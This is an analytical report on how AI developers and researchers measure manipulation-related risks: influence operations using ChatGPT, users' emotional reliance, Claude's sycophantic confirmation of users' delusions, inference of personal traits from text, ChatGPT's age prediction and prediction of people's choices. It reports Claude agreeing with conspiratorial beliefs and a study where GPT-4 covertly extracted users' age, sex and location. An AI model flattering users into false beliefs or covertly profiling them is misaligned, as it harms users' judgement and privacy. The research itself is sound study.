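OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) puts the total number of networks the company had disrupted and reported at over 40. The total covers scams and cyberattacks as well as influence operations. Nobody knows how many networks OpenAI missed, so the total can't show what share it finds. The total could also rise either because misuse is growing or because investigators are getting better at finding it.

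OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) shows how investigators gather evidence of an influence operation. Two groups of users, probably in China, wrote their prompts in Chinese and hid their location. One generated comments blaming data centres for American electricity prices, and the other generated comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs. OpenAI found the same material on X, posted by accounts that were probably fake. It then connected the tariff campaign to other accounts that had never posted text from ChatGPT but had reposted the campaign's material. Some of these accounts and some of the campaign's original accounts had also quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours.

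The operators also exposed themselves by using ChatGPT to edit their internal reports. The data-centre group had it polish work reports on how to build believable personas and avoid detection by Facebook. In an earlier case, described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked it to edit status reports on covert operations. A more careful group could write its reports elsewhere and leave much less evidence.

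OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, to grade how far a campaign spreads across platforms and to real audiences. It put the tariff campaign in Category One, meaning one platform and no sign of wider spread. A Russian campaign reached the lower end of Category Three, which requires several platforms and some sign of a real audience. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026), the campaign promoted a supposed research institute with an index that favoured Russia. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website came from elsewhere. Most of the campaign's social media posts got few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

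The scale measures how far a campaign spreads, but not whether it persuades anyone. A channel with 15,000 followers might convince hundreds of them or none, and some followers may be fake. The small audiences in these reports are also weak evidence that AI-assisted campaigns usually fail, since the most successful ones may have gone undetected.

The reports on scams partly describe how criminals choose their targets. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) lists romance scams and fake legal services among OpenAI's cases from February 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an earlier network that often pursued American men in their forties who worked in medicine, by replying to their posts about golf. The scammers used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages. They combined AI with knowledge of their targets, but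 the report doesn't show that the model worked out anything about those targets.

Anthropic and Google also report on misuse of their models. Anthropic has done so since at least March 2025. Any one company may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that groups may use different models at different stages of their work.

### Emotional reliance and distress on ChatGPT

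OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT when it began working with MIT in 2024, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of that work, which combined data from ordinary users with a randomised trial.

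To study ordinary users, the researchers ran 25 automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations. Some looked for broad themes, such as loneliness or dependence, and others for specific signs, such as the chatbot calling someone "honey". The researchers compared the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of its users, and surveyed 4,076 people from the two groups. Every classifier found more emotional signs in the heavy users' conversations. Even among heavy users, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a small number did so in over half their conversations, a pattern that an average across all users would hide.

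In the trial, participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or topics of their own choice. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. On average, those who finished were less lonely at the end of the trial but socialised less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT.

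People who spent the most time using ChatGPT ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it than the others. But the researchers did not assign how much each person used it, and people who socialised less at the start tended to use it slightly more. So heavy use may cause some of the harm, or people whose lives are getting worse may turn to the chatbot more.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave estimates as shares of all users. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted these shares into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

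| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added. The numbers are also very sensitive to classifier errors, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 1,500 in a million users (0.15%) are strongly attached, and that a classifier finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The reported share would be 0.22%. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.2% of everyone else, the reported share would be 0.32%, even with no change in the users.

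These shares describe users' state but don't measure ChatGPT's effect on them. Many people with suicidal thoughts would have had them anyway, and the conversation may have helped some of them. Attachment to ChatGPT is closer to an effect of the product, but the figure doesn't show whether the chatbot encouraged it.

OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%. The estimate covers only the model's replies, which can improve while users remain just as attached. Clinicians who rated replies about emotional reliance, mental health and suicide agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

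OpenAI has since begun testing for emotional reliance before release. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for it and for signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra lists emotional reliance among six areas OpenAI tests for users it knows or predicts to be under 18, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. OpenAI built these tests from difficult cases and warns that the scores do not measure how often problems occur in ordinary use. It says it continues to monitor its main safety categories after launch.

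OpenAI has also developed summaries that carry safety information forward, so the model can recognise risks that only become clear over time. They cover self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI has named biology and cyber safety as possible next areas. The same approach might help detect slow manipulation, in which each message can also look harmless on its own.

### Anthropic's study of weakened judgement

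Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that Claude was weakening its users' judgement. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. By their definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes the person's beliefs less accurate, or moves the person's value judgements or actions away from their own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for three kinds of distortion:

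- **Beliefs:** in a severe case, Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- **Value judgements:** in a severe case, the user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude.
- **Actions:** in a severe case, the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

To protect privacy, Claude models read the conversations, and the researchers saw summaries of groups of similar ones. A small model removed conversations that were irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, and checked the moderate and severe cases for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or action based on a false belief.

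Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but both were above one in 10,000. Signs that beliefs had actually been distorted appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%. The model found no case in which value judgements had visibly changed. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%).

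In the cases of distorted beliefs, Claude seldom made things up. More often it was sycophantic, agreeing with what users already suspected, for example that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against them. Users then built on that agreement and returned to seek more of it.

The rates are less precise than they look. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. The scale has only four levels, so this standard counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement, which matters when severe cases are so rare. Sharma and colleagues say the study gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

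The researchers also applied the method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. Possible causes include newer models, a change in which users gave ratings, and a greater willingness among users to confide in Claude.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average. They also did so where there were signs that someone had adopted a false belief, but not where someone had acted and regretted it. Satisfaction ratings would therefore miss much of the problem, as OpenAI's user trial missed GPT-4o's flattery.

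### What outsiders can check

These measurements use different denominators, so their rates are not comparable. Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 Claude conversations. OpenAI counted users and messages instead, and defined its categories differently, so the rates don't show whether Claude's users are worse off than ChatGPT's.

| Source | What it counts | Denominator | How often published | What outsiders can check |
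|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's misuse reports | Banned networks and the spread of their posts | None | Every few months | Public posts and websites, but not prompts or account data |
| Phang and colleagues | Emotional signs; changes in well-being | Each user's conversations; 981 trial participants | One study, 2025 | Classifier instructions and the trial's pre-registered questions, but not ordinary users' conversations |
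| OpenAI's estimates of distress | Users and messages showing crisis or attachment | Weekly users; all messages | October 2025; OpenAI warns that later figures may not be comparable | Very little |
| OpenAI's system cards | Replies that follow its safety policies | Difficult test cases | With major releases | Scores, but not the cases drawn from real use |
| Sharma and colleagues | Potential and apparent distortion | 1.5 million conversations | One study, 2026, including a year of rated conversations | Classifier instructions, but not the conversations |

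Publishing the classifier instructions is useful because other developers can run them on their own traffic. But outsiders can't confirm the original rates unless they, or an auditor the company trusts, have access to the conversations.

### The case for and against relying on monitoring

OpenAI is right that laboratory tests can misrepresent real conditions. Phang and colleagues say their participants may have behaved unnaturally because they had to discuss set topics. The people most at risk are also hard to include in experiments, because few conversations involve them and deliberately exposing them to manipulation would be unethical. At Anthropic's rate of one in 300, a sample of 1,000 ordinary conversations would contain about three with a severely vulnerable user.

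Anthropic has made a similar criticism of automated tests. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a user who gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, so a test that asks single questions would miss the danger. Anthropic's remedy is a test in which another model plays the user through a whole conversation, and one inappropriate reply means failure. Developers can run this test before release, so the weakness of simple tests is not a reason to give up testing.

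One weakness of monitoring is that it usually lacks a control group. In an early sample of almost 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. Those data alone can't show whether voice makes people more emotional. When Phang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that it does. The likely explanation for the difference is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

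A company could create a control group by giving different versions of a model to different users, as developers already do to find out which version people like. Phang and colleagues think users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being. Users who volunteer may differ from other users, but that is a smaller problem than having no control group.

Monitoring also records only influence that leaves a trace. In Anthropic's study, most users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended, so they had no reason to complain. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they would have missed anyone who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it. They therefore consider their rates of actual distortion a probable minimum. Small effects on many people are even harder to see. If a chatbot moved ten million users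 two points towards one side of a tax debate, no single conversation would look unusual.

Developers can't monitor conversations with open-weight models that people download and run on their own computers. OpenAI reports that China's covert online operations emphasise Chinese models run this way. For the developers of these models, tests before release are the main chance to measure the risk of covert influence.

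The evidence also comes after people have been exposed. The rise in Anthropic's data began around June 2025, and the company published it the following January. Delay matters more for decisions that are hard to reverse than for political opinions, if those opinions fade as they did in AISI's experiments. Some users in Anthropic's study had ended relationships or lost money because of beliefs that Claude had supported.

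OpenAI's position is therefore sound for measuring how far a campaign spreads and how many users are in distress, but not for judging how persuasive a new model is. Even if the next model were twice as persuasive, the number of banned networks and the share of users showing attachment might stay the same. None of these publications gives a rate of harm at which the developer would have to restrict or withdraw a model.

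## Inferring a person's traits and state

Companies that monitor real conversations use models to infer things about their users, such as whether they are in distress, but publish little on how accurate these inferences are. Most public evidence comes from academic researchers, whose results suggest that a model can work out a stranger's age, home location or job from ordinary writing about as well as a careful human reader, and far more cheaply.

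### Clues in an ordinary post

An invented post reads, "Took the bairns to Whitley Bay on the Metro. It opened the summer I sat my O-levels, and it was late then too." The writer gives no address or age, but Whitley Bay is on the coast near Newcastle, in north-east England, where many people call children "bairns". The Metro there opened in August 1980. Pupils usually sat O-levels, exams England has since replaced, at 16, so the writer was born in about 1964 and would be about 62 in 2026. The bairns may well be the writer's grandchildren, though this is a weaker guess.

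A language model can make these connections without having seen anything by this writer before, because it has learned about dialects, railways and exams from its training text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the study that started most of the current research, gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this manoeuvre.

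Deleting the obvious clues only partly prevents these inferences. Staab and colleagues ran real posts through a commercial tool that removes details such as places, dates, ages and organisations. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring where the writers lived fell from about 86% to 55%. In the invented post, such a tool would probably delete "Whitley Bay" but leave "bairns" and "O-levels".

### Accuracy on labelled profiles

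For their main test, Staab and colleagues took 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users wrote from 2012 to 2016, and spent about 112 hours labelling the users by hand for eight attributes. They kept the 1,066 labels they were reasonably sure of. Nine models then guessed each attribute from the person's comments, making three guesses in order of confidence. Top-1 accuracy is how often the first guess is right, and top-3 accuracy is how often any of the three is right.

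GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was correct 95.2% of the time. The top-three figure overstates its ability, because about a quarter of the labels are for sex, where three guesses are almost certain to include the right answer. Larger models did better, with the smallest Llama 2 model scoring 51% and the largest 66%.

| Attribute | People with a usable label, out of 520 | GPT-4's first guess correct |
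|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

The labellers could judge income with reasonable confidence for only 40 people. GPT-4 got 25 of them right, and its accuracy on the other 480 is unknown. The 85.5% is GPT-4's accuracy on traits that a human reader had already identified, in forums chosen because people were likely to reveal such things, so it doesn't measure how likely a model is to infer any given fact about a stranger.

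The labels are also the researchers' own judgements, which the Reddit users never confirmed. If a labeller and GPT-4 both took "my wife" to mean the writer was a man, the test would count GPT-4 as correct even if the writer was a woman.

The study has no fair human baseline either, because humans wrote the answer key. They also had more information than the models, since they could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web in the hardest cases. The difference in cost and speed is clearer. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models did the work at a hundredth of the cost and 240 times faster.

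A chatbot can also try to draw out personal details during a conversation. Staab and colleagues told GPT-4 to be an engaging conversational partner while secretly finding out the user's age, sex and where they lived. Testing this on real people would be unethical, so other copies of GPT-4 played 20 invented users, with instructions not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time overall. For sex it was right 67.9% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

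### Newer tests and their gaps

Staab and colleagues did not release the Reddit profiles they used, for privacy reasons, and many later tests use invented people instead. According to *SPARC* (2026), which introduces a collection of spoken profiles, the public alternative SynthPAI contains over 7,800 comments that language models wrote while playing made-up characters. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) identified eight attributes in SynthPAI with 86.7% accuracy, using a system that traces each guess to the posts behind it. Strong methods that only read the text scored within two points of that.

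These scores are close to GPT-4's in 2023, but models may have improved since then. The two datasets differ, and each probably includes some answers that no reader could work out from the text, so scores in the high eighties may be near the maximum.

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) set a harder test, asking models to infer 12 attributes from invented profiles that contained images as well as text. The best model, a version of Gemini, averaged 54.25%, while human participants averaged 36.28% on a sample of the same profiles. Every model scored above the human average. The study compares models with people better than the Reddit study did, because its human participants took the test instead of writing the answer key.

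An invented person has a definite age and income, so evaluators have correct answers to score a model's guesses against. But high scores on invented profiles are weaker evidence that a model can infer real people's traits, because the characters may be stereotypes.

There is less evidence on personality, mood and vulnerability, partly because no record like a birth certificate exists to check a guess against. The studies described above had to check guesses about public figures against public opinion, guesses about students against the students' own impressions, and guesses from Claude conversations against other readers' ratings, all of which can be wrong.

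The largest gap concerns long chat histories. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), a study of how people react to inferences from their own chatbot conversations, notes that personal information can accumulate over repeated interactions. This is plausible, since someone may mention a school in March and a pension in June. But there appears to be no published figure for how accurately a current model can infer attributes such as income or health from months of a real person's chats. Results from Reddit may not apply to chats, because people often ask chatbots about somebody else. For example, a model could mistake a 30-year-old woman who spends weeks asking about her father's pension and hip operation for a 70-year-old man.

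### Reading the model's internal picture of the user

A model may refuse to guess about a user, or form an impression that it never mentions. Some researchers therefore look for the impression in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the user's traits or state from the activations.

To build a probe for age, researchers collect conversations with users of known age, run the conversations through the model and record its activations at a chosen point. They then fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates, for example, teenagers from older adults, and test the probe on conversations it wasn't fitted on.

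*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) uses this method in TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows users a chatbot's apparent estimates of their traits and lets them change those estimates. The probes covered age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in a version of Llama 2. "Reading" probes are applied just after a prompt asking about the user, and scored 94% to 98%. "Control" probes are applied at the end of the user's message, which is closer to ordinary use, and scored 91% to 96%.

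Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of this accuracy can be achieved without the language model by training a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences in the same conversations. The table compares this classifier with the published probes. The column for the most common answer gives the score from always guessing that answer.

| Trait | Commonest answer | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
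|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

The wording of the conversations predicts each trait about as well as the reading probe does, and slightly better than the control probe. This is easy because GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 generated the conversations while role-playing users with a given trait. When Garg trained his classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy fell to 76–90% on the three traits he could compare, because part of what it had learned was GPT-3.5's writing style.

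As Garg points out, these scores can't establish that Llama has an internal picture of its users, though it may still have one. Clues like "hook turn" would make a better test, because a model that knows about Melbourne's roads can use the phrase even if a classifier can't because the phrase was missing from its training data. If a probe did much better than a classifier that sees only the wording on conversations full of such clues, the model must have added knowledge of its own.

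Even then, the model might not use what the probe finds. A probe could detect from the activations that a user is 62, even if the model would have given the same reply to a user of 25. TalkTuner's researchers addressed this by shifting the activations along a direction found by a "control probe", for example towards "older adult", to change how the model treated the user. A successful shift shows that the direction can affect replies, but not that it normally does, since an artificial shift may be stronger than anything in an ordinary conversation. The researchers argue that a suitable shift along this direction keeps the activations within their usual range, which weakens this objection.

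A later paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), traces the neurons that contributed to a model's guess about a user's gender. The user writes about going to the gym and lifting heavy weights, and the model fills in the gender field of a Wikipedia-style information box with "male". The tracing is better evidence than a probe score that the model uses such an inference, at least when someone asks for the user's gender. The guess is also a stereotype, so it could be wrong about the user even though researchers can find the inference inside the model.

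*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) shows that a model's internal representation of a person can be far from accurate. The researchers gave a model written profiles of users' tastes, and the resulting activations formed clear groups. For 1,500 of these users, the researchers compared the groups with the genre each user had reviewed most often (romance, crime or action). The match was no better than chance, because the model had grouped the profiles by their wording. A probe trained specifically to find people's favourite genre might have done better, but clear groups in a model's activations are not enough to show that it has inferred people's tastes.

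### Refusing to guess and guessing well

None of the developers' safety frameworks described above sets a threshold for trait inference. Staab and colleagues gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google access to their data before publishing in 2023, so these developers have known about the issue since at least then.

Some system cards report tests on sensitive traits. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, for example, includes a test of whether the voice model declines to guess things about a speaker that the recording can't reveal. A model passes such a test by refusing or hedging as the developer intended, so the score doesn't measure how well the model could guess.

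The models in the Reddit study rarely refused. Meta's and OpenAI's models refused none of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different filter. These figures are from 2023, and current models may refuse much more often.

A new model can refuse more requests to infer personal traits than its predecessor did and also infer those traits more accurately. Suppose it refuses 90% of requests to guess a stranger's religion, up from 20%, and its guesses are right 80% of the time, up from 60%. A refusal test would show a large improvement, but anyone who found a wording the model accepts would get better guesses than before. Refusing these requests also doesn't prevent a chatbot from inferring its user's religion and adjusting its advice without being asked to name it.

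### Age prediction in ChatGPT

Age is the clearest example of a trait whose inference is monitored. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the company began introducing age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer accounts in January 2026. The system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and, if so, restricts content such as sexual role play and gory violence. It uses signals such as the account's age, the times of day the person is active and the age they have given. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics people talk about. An adult whom the system wrongly restricts can prove their age with a selfie or, according to the help page, an identity document.

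OpenAI says it is learning which signals improve accuracy, so it presumably measures accuracy, but neither page gives a figure. The help page describes the system only as "not perfect".

The only figure in circulation comes from a Wall Street Journal report, relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. The same report gives roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, so that rate would mean about 12 million young people misclassified. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, in which adults were put in teen mode. This is a predictable result of OpenAI's policy of choosing the safer setting when a user's age is uncertain.

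OpenAI would need to publish both how often its system misses minors and how often it wrongly restricts adults, because a single accuracy figure could hide either kind of error. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users, of whom 100 million are under 18. A system that classed everyone as an adult would be right for 87.5% of users but protect no minors. A system that missed 12% of minors and wrongly restricted 5% of adults would be right for 94% of users, but more than a quarter of the accounts it restricted would belong to adults.

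An outside test suggests the system can react slowly or miss very strong evidence. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that testers at Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children and technology, sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts over a week. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies took the stated age into account, but the accounts stayed in adult mode.

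The test doesn't give an error rate for real teenagers. The testers' accounts may have looked adult in other ways, such as the hours they were active, and OpenAI doesn't say how long the system needs. According to Daily Sabah's *ChatGPT for Teens deemed ‘unacceptable risk’ to children*, OpenAI disputed the group's wider assessment, saying parental controls may not have been fully active during much of the testing. That doesn't explain why accounts whose users said they were 13 remained adult accounts. The most likely explanation is that the chatbot and the age system are largely separate, so information the chatbot uses in its reply may have little or no effect on the account's status.

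For the same reason, even a published error rate for age prediction would be weak evidence of how well OpenAI's language models infer age from text. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* groups the system with YouTube's, which also infers age from how people use the service.

### The level of monitoring

The accuracy of trait inference has been measured only in one-off studies. Researchers share a method, and *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) still adapts the prompt from 2023, with three guesses per attribute. But each team chooses its own models and data, and no organisation appears to publish comparable results across successive generations of models. Probes of models' internal representations of users are also limited to one-off studies. OpenAI has published no measurement of age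 prediction in ChatGPT, although it probably has one.

There is a reasonable case for leaving trait inference out of safety frameworks. A correct guess about a person does harm only when someone acts on it, and personal information added little to persuasion in AISI's experiments. Companies may also consider trait inference a matter for privacy rules, which apply whether or not a model is close to causing a catastrophe.

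The main reasons to measure this capability regularly are the risk to privacy and the low cost of using it. Staab and colleagues cite an older finding that location, gender and date of birth are enough to uniquely identify half of the American population. An approximate age is less revealing than a date of birth, but combined with a town and an occupation it could still expose someone who writes under a false name. A stalker or a police state could always do this by hand, one person at a time. With a model, either could do it for everyone on a forum at a hundredth of the cost, and a more accurate model would misidentify fewer people.

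## Predicting what people will choose

A model that correctly infers that a woman is 62 and careful with money may still fail to predict whether she will switch banks. Tests of such predictions have covered far more people than tests of trait inference. Current models predict people's answers to opinion surveys fairly well but are much worse at predicting what a particular person will do when money is at stake.

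### Averages, spreads and individuals

Choice prediction covers three tasks: forecasting a group's average response, the spread of responses within it, and one person's choice. Success at one does not guarantee success at another. Suppose ten people each receive £10 and can give any of it to charity. Five give everything and five give nothing, so the average gift is £5. The table compares three forecasts with what the ten people gave.

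| Forecast | Average gift | Spread of gifts | People predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives £5 | Right | Wrong | 0 of 10 |
| Five give £10 and five give nothing, but with the wrong people in each group | Right | Right | 0 of 10 |
| Correct for everyone except one giver, who is expected to give nothing | £1 too low | Nearly right | 9 of 10 |

A charity planning its budget needs only the average. A fraudster deciding whom to call needs to know who will give.

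### Scores and baselines

Forecasts about individuals are hard to score because people are inconsistent. Someone who says taxes are too high may say two weeks later that they are about right. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, therefore asked people the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and divided the model's accuracy by each person's consistency. They call the result normalised accuracy.

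Suppose a woman answers 100 questions and repeats 81 of her answers two weeks later. A model correctly predicts 69 of her original answers, so its normalised accuracy is 0.69 / 0.81 = 0.85. This means that the model matched her original answers 85% as often as she did, not that it was right 85% of the time.

Normalised accuracy can exceed 1. If the woman gives her settled view 90% of the time and slips otherwise, her two sets of answers will agree on about 81% of the questions. A model that always predicted her settled view would match 90% of her original answers and score 1.11.

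The bottom of the scale is more misleading, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the respondent can score well above zero. In the latest version of their study, Park and colleagues found that always guessing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, while people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives this guess a normalised accuracy of 0.75.

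A fair test also needs a demographic baseline, a forecast based on a few facts such as age, gender, race and political views. If a model given a woman's life story does no better than one given only the fact that she is a 62-year-old conservative, it is just predicting what such people usually say.

### Simulations of 1,052 Americans

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 people to represent the American population. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours, on subjects from their childhood to their views on policing. The researchers gave a language model each person's full transcript and told it to answer as that person would. They tested the model on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and on a personality questionnaire and five economic games.

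In the 2024 version, the simulations matched 68.9% of people's survey answers, a normalised accuracy of 0.85. Simulations based on demographics scored 0.71, and those based on a paragraph people wrote about themselves scored 0.70.

The researchers have since repeated the tests with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and added simulations that also use each person's answers to other survey questions. In the table, the error in the games ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1.

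| Basis of the forecast | Survey answers matched | Correlation with personality scores | Error in economic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, or the average | 59.3% | Not applicable | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

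On the survey, giving the model the interview and the person's other answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the person's own consistency. Giving it demographics closed about a twentieth. These are the strongest published results for predicting the opinions of named individuals with a current general-purpose model, and they show that the model used information about the person, not just about people of that type.

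When the researchers deleted 80% of each interview transcript at random, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. They estimate that a transcript contains the answer to about one survey question in ten and evidence for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. People may reveal as much to a chatbot over several weeks, though less systematically than to an interviewer with a list of topics.

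A newer model doesn't seem to have improved accuracy much. With interviews alone, it was 68.9% in the 2024 version and 69.4% with Opus 5.5. The comparison is rough because people's own consistency also differs between the two versions, which suggests that the questions or scoring changed.

In the economic games, people made decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger. The interviews did not improve the predictions, and no simulation did meaningfully better than predicting the average for everyone. Park and colleagues attribute this to the model overestimating how much people maximise their earnings. They also trained a smaller model on the participants' own responses. This cut the error to 0.24, but the model gave nearly the same answer for almost everyone, so it captured how people play in general and hardly distinguished between individual players.

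People's past actions may predict such choices better than what they say about themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the six-round game, models that saw a player's earlier decisions forecast cooperation fairly well. But that study used a different game and score.

### Digital twins

A simulation of a particular person is often called a digital twin. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for building such twins. It contains the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions on topics such as personality, reasoning and economic preferences. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built from these data matched people's answers about 72% of the time, a normalised accuracy of 0.88. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) put new questions to the same kind of twins and their human counterparts, and described five ways the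 twins distort human responses.

A twin can sound like a real individual without matching the person it simulates. Park and colleagues tested this by comparing each simulation with the person and with a generic simulation that had no personal information. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Simulations based on interview and survey answers agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. Checking only whether the replies sounded human would have missed this difference.

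### Centaur and its critics

Survey answers have no consequences for the people who give them, so psychologists also want to predict behaviour in experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, called Centaur, to do this. The training data, Psych-101, contain 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments, rewritten as text. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and has to learn which pays better.

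The researchers set aside data from a tenth of the participants for testing. Given the record of a session up to some point, Centaur assigned a probability to each possible next choice. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual choice, averaged over all choices, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58 and a collection of specialised psychological models 0.56. These scores are equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of about 64%, 56% and 57% respectively.

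Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments outside its training data. One was a familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another had three slot machines, while the training data had no experiments with exactly three. Centaur also did better on logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of its training.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) doubt that the model understands the experiments. They took four tasks on which it did especially well and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always press J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four. Given only the sequence of choices, it outperformed those models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as whether someone tends to repeat or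 alternate their answers. They also found that it did significantly better with the real instructions, so it makes some use of them.

This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but a weaker one to its value as a predictor, because a person's habit of repeating an answer helps predict what they will do next. The test with false instructions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the record still showed the participant's earlier choices. A good forecaster who saw that the participant had not pressed J every time should have ignored the instruction to do so.

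*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicts the next choice well but behaves differently from people when it plays through a task by itself. Binz and colleagues had found human-like behaviour in three such simulations, so the result may depend on the task or on what researchers measure. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) suggests that hidden regularities in Psych-101 may explain some of Centaur's success. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers, a psychologist, found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of people.

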